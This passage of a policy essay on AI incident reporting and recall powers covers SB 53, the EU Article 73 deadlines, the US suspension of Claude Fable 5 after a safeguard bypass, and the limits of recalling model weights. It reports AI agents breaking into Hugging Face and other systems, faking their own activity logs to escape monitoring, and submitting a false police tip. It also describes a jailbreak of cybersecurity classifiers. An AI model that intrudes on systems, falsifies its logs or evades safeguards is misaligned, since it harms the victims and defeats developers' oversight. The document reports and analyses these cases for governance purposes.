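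American lawmakers are instead openly bargaining over pre-emption, the power of federal law to override state law. Companies want one national rule in place of fifty, and safety advocates want a strong federal standard if the states are to lose theirs. Cimino described the bargain this way and added that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any AI law that doesn't limit regulation somewhere. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on developers, and its sponsors had California, New York and Illinois in mind.

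The terms of that bargain may soon change. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November, by at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. On 19 November Trahan published a revised outline of the FRONTIER Act that would let states keep laws that protect people better than the federal one. Lieu, who joins the Democratic leadership in January, has said he would reject a bill that bars states from setting stricter rules than the federal standard.

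## Whether incident reports arrive in time to be useful

Nearly all of these laws and bills require developers to report incidents, because an authority cannot order a recall over a failure it does not know about. A report helps only if somebody notices the failure, traces it to a model and tells the authority while there is still harm to prevent. In 2026 several AI agents broke into other people's systems, and the victims' governments or the public often did not hear about it until months later.

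### How a reporting duty works

Lawmakers first have to define an incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts both events that caused harm and near misses that could have. No definition was generally accepted as of July 2025. This broad definition suits the many uses of reports, including preventing a repeat, spotting new kinds of risk, checking whether safeguards work and pricing insurance.

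California and New York chose a much narrower definition, and it is the same in both states. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, a "critical safety incident" is one of four things:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's trained parameters, or alters or steals them, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true. That means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a short list of causes such as weapons and unsupervised cyberattacks.
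3. The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and only if it shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The duty to report applies to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Members of the public may also report, and Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a confidential portal for them.

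The EU sets a lower reporting threshold for high-risk systems. A single death caused "directly or indirectly" by the system is enough, as the law firm Freshfields explains in *EU AI Act unpacked #30*. General-purpose models with systemic risk have a separate reporting duty, with deadlines in the EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025).

| Regime | When the clock starts | Ordinary deadline | Shorter deadlines |
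|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force) | The developer discovers the incident | 15 days | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to believe so reasonably | 72 hours | 24 hours, on the same condition as in California |
| EU high-risk systems, Article 73 (main duties for these systems start in December 2027) | The provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the incident | 15 days | 10 days for a death; 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread breach of EU law |
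| EU code of practice (voluntary) | The developer becomes aware that its model was involved | 15 days | 10 days for a death; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |

The event that starts a reporting deadline matters as much as the number of days allowed. In California, a developer that investigates slowly also delays its deadline. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) partly closes this gap by also starting the 72 hours when the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, even if it has not reached a formal conclusion. For signatories of the EU code, the count starts when they learn that their model was involved, which may be long after the harm if it happened at another company. In all four regimes, the deadline does not start until the failure is noticed.

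California's emergency services office must review each incident report and may pass it to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, according to CounselStack's copy of the statute. The reports stay out of public records, but from 2027 the office will send lawmakers an anonymised summary each year. New York's office will do much the same from 2028. Neither office can order a developer to act on a report.

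The European Commission's *Article 73* text is the only one of the four that sets a deadline for the authority, which has seven days to take appropriate measures. Under the EU's general law on unsafe products, these can include withdrawal and recall. If a provider used its full 15 days and the authority then used its full seven, the authority would act 22 days after somebody became aware of the incident. In the worked example, a model that does harm of 100 a month would do about 73 in that time, and one that does 1,200 a month would do 880, more than three times the benefit a safe model would bring in two years.

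The European Commission has also been late. The Act required it to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025, but in late September it had only a draft (European Commission, 2025). Freshfields notes that the draft leaves out the separate duty on general-purpose models.

### What the thresholds miss

The first big test of California's law came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. At a 10 August hearing covered by the San Francisco news site Mission Local, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in the emergency services office, said the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

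Snow's reading is defensible, but others are possible. Only the fourth kind of incident could apply, because the first three require injury or enormous damage. An outside investigation by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that some agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks a lot like deceiving a developer to escape its monitoring. They did this during an evaluation, but it was designed to measure hacking skill, so a lawyer could argue that the exception for evaluations does not apply. It is harder to decide whether the episode showed a "materially increased catastrophic risk". The statute doesn't say how to measure that, and a developer makes the first judgment about its own model.

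A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that the law was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is a good answer for an ordinary break-in, but a weaker one when the company's own AI agents carry out the intrusion.

Under this definition, if someone stole the parameters of a leading model, the first heading would require no report until a person was hurt. By then the thief could have copied the model many times, and no recall order would reach the copies.

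Legislators in both states had considered broader definitions of a reportable incident. According to a California State Assembly analysis, SB 53 was amended to limit certain kinds of incident "to those that actually result in harm". New York's first text, as summarised by National Law Review, covered the theft or escape of a model's parameters, a critical failure of its controls and unauthorised use. Such an event was reportable if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", and a spokesman for the bill's sponsor said this could include events that had not yet led to harm (San Francisco Public Press, *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*). The 2026 amendments replaced that definition with California's.

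Under the narrower definition, an authority hears only about harm and learns nothing from the near misses that come before it. Suppose that one dangerous failure in twenty causes serious harm, the other nineteen are near misses, and the failures are independent. Then there is a 95 per cent chance that the first failure is a near miss, and on average 19 near misses happen before the first serious harm. For a model whose worst failure would be a single catastrophe, a near-miss report is the only kind that can arrive in time to help prevent it.

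If every near miss had to be reported, an office with a small staff could receive so many reports that it overlooked the one that mattered. A leading model handles an enormous number of requests, and every dangerous one that a filter blocks is in some sense a near miss. A workable rule would therefore have to single out near misses in which the last safeguard failed or only luck prevented harm. New York's original phrase about evidence of increased risk was a vague attempt to do this.

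The other gap is failures inside the developer's own systems. Article 73 covers only products already on the market. California's duty extends to internal use, but the same high thresholds apply to incidents there. Large developers in the state must also send it regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in internal use. The EU code is broader. Its signatories undertake to report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", and it names cyberattacks and the escape of a model's parameters. But it is as narrow as the state laws on near misses, which signatories have to report only as background to an incident that did serious harm.

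### Months before anybody outside knew

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Nobody told the Australian government until September. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

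In July a small Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip went to spam, but the police objected that Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026).

Two more cases involve OpenAI. Mission Local noted that in September Reuters linked the company to agents that had hijacked a German website in May, an incident OpenAI had not disclosed. OpenAI has also acknowledged that it detected irregular activity by its agents in May, about two months before it announced the Hugging Face intrusion. That activity may not all belong to the same incident, so two months is only a rough measure of the delay.

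As far as anyone knows, the harm in the Medicare and police cases was small, so the delays mattered little. But word of the failures took two or three months to reach the people affected, even though both developers ran the models on their own computers and had every technical means of looking for problems. The deadlines in the table would have governed only the last few days of that time. Cutting a 15-day deadline to 72 hours would save 12 days, a small part of the delay.

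The duties in the table probably would not have sent the news to the right place either. All four require reports to authorities, and none requires a developer whose agent breaks into a system to tell that system's owner. EU privacy law goes further. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to notify the data protection authority of a breach within 72 hours and, in some cases, to notify the people whose data leaked. California's list of bodies to which the state may forward a report does not include foreign governments. So even if OpenAI had reported the Medicare breach to California officials the next day, the statute would not have expressly provided a way for them to tell the Australian government.

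### Who notices first

*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, by Ummara Mumtaz, Rabi Noor and Summaya Mumtaz (May 2026), is the largest attempt to measure whether reporting duties work. They started with 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database and kept those from 2020 onwards that concerned the governance of deployed systems. After they removed scams, impersonation, misinformation and copyright disputes, 480 incidents remained.

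The researchers then compared each incident with nine duties drawn from the EU's AI Act, the GDPR and the voluntary risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Software searched the news reports and the database's fields for signs that each duty had been met, such as words about monitoring, notification or recall. For every duty that applied, the incident was rated compliant, partly compliant, non-compliant or lacking enough evidence.

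About 77 per cent of the 480 incidents showed no sign of the monitoring that the AI Act requires after release. Of the incidents serious enough to fall under Article 73 of the Act, about 83 per cent showed no sign of a report to an authority. Organisations' own monitoring uncovered only 24 of the 480 incidents, or 5 per cent. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and lawsuits exposed the other 456.

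Mumtaz and colleagues put most weight on the contrast between incidents that organisations found themselves, of which 87.5 per cent at least partly met the AI Act's monitoring duty, and the rest, of which 5.3 per cent did. But the software used the way an incident came to light as one of its two signs of monitoring, so an incident caught by internal monitoring was already likely to score well. The comparison is weak evidence that monitoring improves anything else. The researchers also acknowledge that 24 cases are few, and that organisations which monitor may simply be better run.

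There are other reasons to read the figures cautiously. Article 73 applied to none of these incidents because the high-risk duties had not started, so "non-compliant" means that a company omitted something the law did not yet require. A report to an authority may also be confidential and never appear in the press. The database includes only failures that became public, so it misses faults that companies find and fix quietly. The 5 per cent figure is therefore too low as an estimate for AI failures in general, but it is better evidence about the failures that reach the public, most of which outsiders discover.

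Mumtaz and colleagues found some form of recall, suspension or removal in 57.5 per cent of their incidents, usually after outside pressure. This seems to conflict with Perez, who found that nobody stopped the harmful system in roughly 80 per cent of cases from the same database. The samples differ, because only Perez included deepfakes and frauds. Mumtaz and colleagues' keyword search may also have counted articles in which somebody merely demanded a recall, so Perez's lower rate is probably the safer guide to how often harmful systems are stopped.

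### GovAI's seven recommendations

In September 2026 the research organisation GovAI published *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief by Zaheed Kara on how to repair the reporting rules. The brief starts from the fact that the public learned of the year's incidents from researchers, government testers, the companies that the agents had breached and the developers' own announcements. Mandatory reports played no visible part. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation or require developers to share what they learn with one another routinely.

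Two of the seven recommendations would widen the duty to report, so that it covered near misses and also incidents that developers' models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. These changes would have settled the argument over Hugging Face, because it would not have mattered that the agents were taking a test or that nobody was hurt.

A third recommendation is for independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, investigate the Hugging Face intrusion, but limited them to events from 26 June to 13 July, although it had seen irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, told Mission Local that the resulting report was good but left open what OpenAI knew and when. An investigator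 with legal powers would not have needed to accept those terms.

GovAI also asks for more reliable attribution of agents, which would make it easier to trace a failure to a model. A company that discovers an intruder sees commands and network traffic, but these may not show which developer's agent sent them, or even that an AI agent did. If agents carried reliable identification, the victim could call the developer the same day instead of waiting for the developer to notice.

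Attribution is of little use without records, so the fifth recommendation is to specify which data developers must preserve. The faked logs at OpenAI suggest that agents should not be able to edit those records. EU law has the beginnings of such a rule in Article 73, which requires a provider investigating an incident to tell the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could obscure the cause. A developer that rolls back a model in a hurry would do well to keep a copy of the faulty version so that the cause can still be investigated.

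GovAI's last two recommendations are a trial of safe harbours, which would give some legal protection to developers that report early and candidly, and a process for following up on reports. Developers would draw up plans for fixing each failure, authorities would check that they carry them out, and the whole industry would hear the lessons. At present, a developer with the same weakness as a rival might not learn of the problem until California publishes its annual summary, which will not name the company or the model.

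These seven proposals would bring more incidents to officials' attention and make them easier to trace, but none would require anyone to monitor agents closely enough to notice a failure. The lack of such monitoring was much of the problem in the police case.

### The case for late reports

Some supporters of incident reporting do not expect a report to stop the harm it describes. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, reasoned that no safety policy prevents every bad outcome, so governments need to know what goes wrong in practice. Reports would let existing regulators use the powers they have and would show which powers they lack. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues defend SB 53 on similar grounds.

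Incident reports that arrive late can still be useful if the harm is likely to recur. OpenAI rolled back its flattering version of GPT-4o within about five days, so a report due in 15 days would have come too late to help its users. Other developers could still have learned from it to test for flattery, and officials could have learned how many people had received dangerous replies. Reports are much less useful for a disaster that happens only once, because the evidence comes from the disaster itself.

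The events of 2026 support half of the argument, in that evidence did change minds. OpenAI's leaders, who had opposed SB 1047, called for SB 53 to be strengthened after the Hugging Face intrusion. But that evidence came from OpenAI's voluntary disclosure. The mandatory reporting system, which was meant to produce such evidence, had excluded the incident. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. Newsom's office told critics that SB 53 was "designed to be updated", and Singer, Ziosi and colleagues agree that California still has to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

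Safe harbours, which protect developers from liability, might bring reports sooner. Without one, a developer that reports a failure gives evidence to anyone who later sues it, so its lawyers have reason to advise waiting until the facts are certain. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggests combining safe harbours with a kind of bond, which developers would pay before joining a reporting scheme and get back in stages as long as they took part in good faith.

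But liability also makes developers careful. A recall power by itself deters little, so broad immunity would remove the stronger deterrent. A narrower rule could bar plaintiffs from using the report as evidence but leave the developer liable for the harm. There is little evidence yet about how much sooner AI developers would report incidents under either rule, which is a good reason to run GovAI's trial before writing immunity into a statute. In the Philadelphia case, immunity could have shortened only the part of the two months after Anthropic found the tip.

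## Whether a recall power is used well: the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Once officials know that an AI model may be dangerous, they can do harm by failing to recall it or by recalling it without good reason. Perez illustrates both errors with the red stop button on an escalator. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the button, and he died ten days later. But pressing the button for no good reason can injure riders. The US government's suspension of two Anthropic models in June 2026 is the best evidence so far about how officials use a recall power.

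### Three days on the market

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Mythos 5, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, went only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. The public received Claude Fable 5, which had classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and pass risky ones to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours trying to break these safeguards before the launch.

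Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way around some of Fable's cybersecurity safeguards and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also raised the matter with the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Jassy stressed that the cyber abilities of other companies' models worried him too.

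Officials phoned Anthropic at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, without giving details of the threat, according to a company source quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At 5.21 p.m. a letter arrived from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any foreign national anywhere, including its own employees, because export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Anthropic had no way to check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, phoned Lutnick about this consequence, Lutnick told him it was the goal, according to a US official in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

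The government acted on Amazon's warning in about a day, whereas the FDA took four years to withdraw the drug Makena after a trial found no benefit. Restoring the models took longer than suspending them. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, where the National Security Agency and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models, judged its first changes insufficient. On 26 June Lutnick allowed approved American organisations to use Mythos again. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable became publicly available again the next day.

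Anthropic redeployed Fable 5 with a new classifier. According to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but also stops more harmless requests during routine programming.

### Whether the grounds were good

The administration argued that Anthropic had refused to fix a fault in Fable 5. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, said a partner trusted by both sides had bypassed the barrier between the public model and Mythos's unrestricted abilities. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports his claim that officials asked Amodei to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and that Amodei declined. Sources close to Anthropic deny that he refused and say officials never explained the problem. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns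 about Chinese access* reported a second motive, a suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says officials never mentioned this when they discussed the weakness in Fable.

Anthropic's main argument was that the technique gave attackers nothing new. It had exposed a few minor software flaws, and several weaker models found the same flaws in Anthropic's later tests. If that is right, the suspension prevented very little harm, because attackers could have used another product. The 1988 ruling on General Motors' X-cars relied on the same kind of comparison with rival products.

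The government answered that Fable's safeguards restricted access to abilities that rival models did not have, so even a small weakness in them was a concern. Anthropic itself said that someone would probably eventually find a universal bypass, which unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. The two sides therefore agreed that the safeguards were imperfect but disagreed about whether Amazon's finding showed they were weaker than expected.

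On the published evidence, a complete suspension looks excessive, but much of that evidence comes from Anthropic, and the government has released no technical finding. Accounts of what the government's testers at CAISI thought are also hard to reconcile. Anthropic says they found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong, whereas the official who spoke to Axios said CAISI had rejected the first repairs.

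In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, Zvi Mowshowitz, the newsletter writer who later criticised Anthropic's draft bill, argues that the technique was not a bypass. But he also argues that the White House must be able to demand that a company take such a model offline, that its demands deserve some deference in an emergency, and that Anthropic should have complied. There is a good case for complying, because a company that pauses a three-day-old model for an evening loses little and can dispute the evidence while the model is off.

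The order was also poorly aimed, because it restricted users by nationality while the reported danger came from what the model could do. If Anthropic had been able to identify foreign users, Americans could have kept using the technique and, as R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out, could have passed the results to anyone abroad. The order also shut out foreign safety institutes, which help to find such faults. O'Brien and colleagues include filters on dangerous outputs in their list of corrections, and a filter eventually settled the dispute.

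### Deciding in advance when to stop a model

Six days after the order, four members of the House of Representatives sent Lutnick twelve questions about it. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Members of Congress, 2026), they said they understood that the department had relied on a rule about military intelligence uses abroad. They asked what evidence it had of such a use, whether it had tested rival models against the same standard, and who could restore access and on what criteria. Five weeks later, two of the four, Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte, each introduced a bill on stopping AI models. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Fortune that the order was "on very shaky legal ground". The president's executive order of 2 June could not provide a legal basis, because it expressly did not authorise mandatory licensing of new models.

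R Street objected that the government had acted on a third party's claim, with no published criteria and no notice. It feared that any administration could now use the same tool against a company it found inconvenient. Anthropic was already suing the Pentagon for designating it a supply-chain risk, which made that concern hard to dismiss, although Sacks denied any connection. Anthropic usually wants more regulation than R Street does, but largely agreed with it here. The company accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases, and asked for a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

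The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, set out what such a process might contain. The Commerce Department would publish which abilities trigger a review, how severe a fault must be to count as an emergency rather than something the developer can patch, what notice a company receives, and how it can appeal. Congress would then put these criteria into law. CAISI would assess safety, and the export-control bureau could restrict a model only on CAISI's written finding. Before suspending public access, the government would have to make a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm" and send it to congressional committees within 48 hours. The suspension would lapse after thirty days unless new evidence justified renewal.

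These rules would probably have prevented the Fable order, since nobody had shown any harm. But they would also stop officials from acting on a model that was about to help someone black out a city, because the harm would not have begun. The ongoing-harm test suits faults such as GPT-4o's flattery, which do damage gradually. A law would also need a ground for acting on the risk of sudden disasters, like the "imminent catastrophic risk" in the FRONTIER Act. The thirty-day limit would not have shortened the suspension, because Lutnick lifted the controls after 18 days. The written finding would have mattered more, because Anthropic, and perhaps a court, could have examined it.

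The Atlantic Council also sees a danger in giving CAISI this role. Companies may stop sharing information with their tester if that information can lead to a shutdown, so the council wants review thresholds that don't depend on voluntary disclosures. Companies may also become wary of reporting faults in other firms' models, now that Amazon's warning has led to its partner's product being taken off the market.

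Anthropic is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily an attacker could use it, and how easily others could discover it. With a shared scale on 12 June, both sides could have argued about the severity of the bypass instead of Amodei's attitude. But the companies drafting the scale sell the models it would apply to, so a regulator should not simply adopt their thresholds.

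No country has a complete set of such rules. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. None fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when the system may run again. Fable's return went from repairs to testing to limited access to general release, but officials improvised this sequence.

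### From recall to approval in advance

The suspension lasted less than three weeks, but it led to more control before release. Anthropic promised to give designated officials expanded early access to future models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, so that they could test the models and safeguards before broad release. It also promised to tell the government quickly about serious bypasses of its safeguards. Lutnick announced that his department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported, although no statute required that approval.

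On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the White House now wanted OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved partners, the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The preview began the next day with about 20 companies. OpenAI proposed names and officials responded to them, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). CAISI evaluated the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to answer its questions. The public got GPT-5.6 on 9 July, after the administration approved a broad release.

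OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) calls the arrangement a short-term step and the strongest path to wider availability, but argues that it should not become the default. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab had already told Fortune that the government was using powers meant for other purposes to create "a backdoor licensing regime".

The Fable order was only one cause of this regime. The executive order of 2 June had already called for a voluntary review of up to 30 days before release. Anthropic had chosen to limit an earlier Mythos model in April, and OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for a month. But the details of the voluntary review were not due until August, and a customer list that needed government approval went well beyond it. The suspension's most likely effect was to make the request to OpenAI very hard to refuse. One person familiar with the Anthropic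 dispute told Axios that companies would no longer defy the White House.

Economic theory helps explain why a recall power can have this effect. In Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani's analysis, a firm tests more before release if its product might later be withdrawn. But a firm that does not know the standard for withdrawal cannot tell how much testing is enough, so it has a reason to ask the regulator first. Suppose a recall would cost a developer 60, and the developer estimates the chance of a recall at 30 per cent if it launches without asking and 5 per cent if officials have cleared the model. Clearance then saves it 15 on average, so it will accept a delay that costs 10. If published criteria let the developer check its own model and reduce the chance of a recall without clearance to 10 per cent, clearance would save only 3, and the developer would launch without it.

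Approval before release does not, however, rule out a later suspension. Anthropic says that the government had explicitly approved Fable's release, and the government suspended the model three days later. In the letter that partly restored Mythos, Lutnick reserved the right to change the terms and the list of approved users at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). American developers now face something close to prior approval, but without the kind of promise Ottaviani and Wickelgren considered, that the government will not reopen its decision. Adam Thierer of R Street and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, another think tank, predict in R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of 'ad hoc' AI regulation* (2026) that companies will "slow-walk new models". GPT-5.6 reached the public 13 days after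 its preview began, a delay too short to be strong evidence for or against this prediction.

The new control also left a large gap, because a review of public access to a model cannot prevent an accident in the developer's own tests. While officials were reviewing who could use GPT-5.6, agents that OpenAI was testing internally with reduced safeguards broke into Hugging Face. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) argue that regulators concentrate on the terms of public release and pay too little attention to how companies deploy and contain their models.

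### When too many people depend on a model

The suspension did harm even though Fable was three days old and Anthropic's other models kept working. Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or contractual remedy. Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and the order removed it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a nation that relies on others for its technology can be unplugged overnight.

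Officials would have much more reason to hold back from withdrawing a model that had been in use for two years and that banks and hospitals relied on. In the worked example, a model has 20 months of use ahead of it and brings a benefit of 10 a month if it is safe or harm of 100 a month if it is not. Withdrawing it now prevents 2,000 of harm if it is unsafe and loses 200 of benefit if it is safe. If nobody depends on the model, the regulator should withdraw it once the chance that it is unsafe exceeds about 9 per cent. If withdrawal would also cause 1,000 of disruption, whether the model is safe or not, that threshold rises to about 55 per cent.

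Some hesitation is therefore sensible, but it becomes a failure when officials give the disruption too much weight. They are likely to do so because the people a recall inconveniences know who to blame, while those it protects may never learn they were in danger.

OpenAI came under strong pressure of this kind after it released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT at the same time. Users protested, some because they had built GPT-4o into their work and others because they were attached to it. Within about a day Altman promised to bring it back for paying subscribers, and it returned within days. He later said it had been a mistake to suddenly remove models that people depended on. The protests cannot have come only from people who lacked a capable model, because GPT-5 was newer and more capable than GPT-4o.

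No regulator took part, and OpenAI had not presented the removal as a safety measure, so the episode shows how users react, not how officials would. But a regulator that withdrew GPT-4o because of its flattery would have faced the same protests. Some of the users most attached to it may have been among those most at risk, so the number of complaints is a poor guide to whether a model should stay available.

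Governments can also become dependent on AI models. On 5 June 2026, a week before the Fable order, a presidential memorandum told national security agencies to ensure that no company could, without federal approval, disable an AI system that the armed forces rely on. Hendrix (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, points out that the US government then made Anthropic do to allied governments what the memorandum says no vendor may do to the United States. The provision could also slow the recall of a faulty model, because a developer would need the consent of the agencies that depend on the model to withdraw it from military use.

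Regulators can reduce this pressure by limiting the disruption a reversal causes. A developer that sends blocked requests to an older model, as Anthropic does with Fable, keeps its users from losing service completely, and customers that have tested a fallback can tolerate a shutdown. The rules can also change who has to act. The Atlantic Council's thirty-day limit guards against overuse of the power. To guard against hesitation, a regulator could use the expiring clearance that Lee, Kramer and colleagues proposed for medical devices, so that a doubtful model would not stay in use because officials did nothing.

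## Whether a recall can reach every copy of a model

When officials recall a model, their order has to reach every copy in use, but it usually goes to the developer, who may not hold them all. Anyone who has the model's weights (its trained parameters) and enough computing power can run it, so how far a recall reaches depends on who has the weights.

| How people get the model | Who can switch it off | What remains afterwards |
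|---|---|---|
| The developer's own service | The developer | Earlier outputs, and models trained on them |
| Another company's service, such as a cloud provider's | The host, or the developer if their arrangement allows it | The same, plus any copy the host keeps |
| Weights on a customer's own machines | The customer | Any copy the customer doesn't delete |
| Stolen weights | The thief | Every copy that the police cannot find |
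| Published weights | Each holder, for that holder's copy only | Copies and modified versions all over the world |

### From the developer's servers to the customer's

A developer can end access to a model through its own service without anyone's help. OpenAI replaced a flattering version of GPT-4o in about a day, and Anthropic cut off Claude Fable 5 within hours. But users keep what the model has already produced, and another company may have trained its own model on that output, a practice called distillation that passes on some of the original's ability. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports a widespread belief that Chinese laboratories made much of their recent progress this way, though several of them deny it. A recall of the original would not cover these imitations, and its developer might not know about them.

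Developers also supply models through other companies, which run them on their own computers. On 13 October 2026, the House of Commons committee on business and science questioned four AI companies, two of which said what they would do if a British intelligence agency or the AI Security Institute (AISI) warned them that a model was dangerous. Tom Duff Gordon, OpenAI's policy head for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, said OpenAI would check the warning immediately. He said that if OpenAI controlled the model, it could stop training or deploying it, or decide not to release it. Lord Booth-Smith, Anthropic's policy head for the same region, said Anthropic would take a model off the market if an agency presented convincing evidence.

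TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* reports that both men added that their power to switch off a model depends on who provides it. Duff Gordon told the MPs that OpenAI does not always control its models when someone else provides them. LBC's *OpenAI 'not racing to the bottom' on AI safety, MPs told* also quotes him as saying that OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra before release because "it didn't refuse enough". Stopping a model at that stage is much easier because no customer has it yet.

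Anthropic's promise leaves the company to judge which evidence is convincing, and the Fable dispute showed how widely a company and a government can disagree about that. The MPs had little besides this promise to rely on. Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026) reports that AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told them the institute cannot prevent a company from releasing a model, even one it considers dangerous.

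A regulator could close much of this gap by sending its order to the hosting companies as well, and it could check in advance that a recall would work. In November, an expert panel convened by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, recommended that developers of large systems show they can shut down their models in an emergency, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Such a demonstration would prove more if it included the copies that other companies host.

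Some customers run a model on their own machines, where the developer may have no access to it. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it cannot see its models once the Pentagon has deployed them, and that it has no technical ability to control them and no "kill switch". The company had a reason to play down its influence, because it was fighting the Pentagon's decision to designate it a supply-chain risk. Gulf News' *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology* describes the filing as an attempt to rebut the government's case. The court upheld the designation in September.

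If Anthropic's account is right, it could warn the Pentagon about a faulty model and offer a replacement, but the Pentagon would decide whether to install it. The Pentagon had objected to a supplier that might interfere with its systems, so it did not want Anthropic to be able to recall a model. Such customers are at least few and easy to find.

Someone who steals a model's weights is hard to find and unlikely to obey a recall order. The thief also gets the weights without the filters that the developer runs around them. After a theft, officials can only hope to find the copies or persuade cloud companies not to run them. Recall powers therefore can't replace a rule requiring developers to protect their weights.

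### Published weights

According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer watch for misuse, improve the safeguards, ban users or withdraw the model. These options are "lost permanently". A licence that forbids certain uses helps little. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points to allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited.

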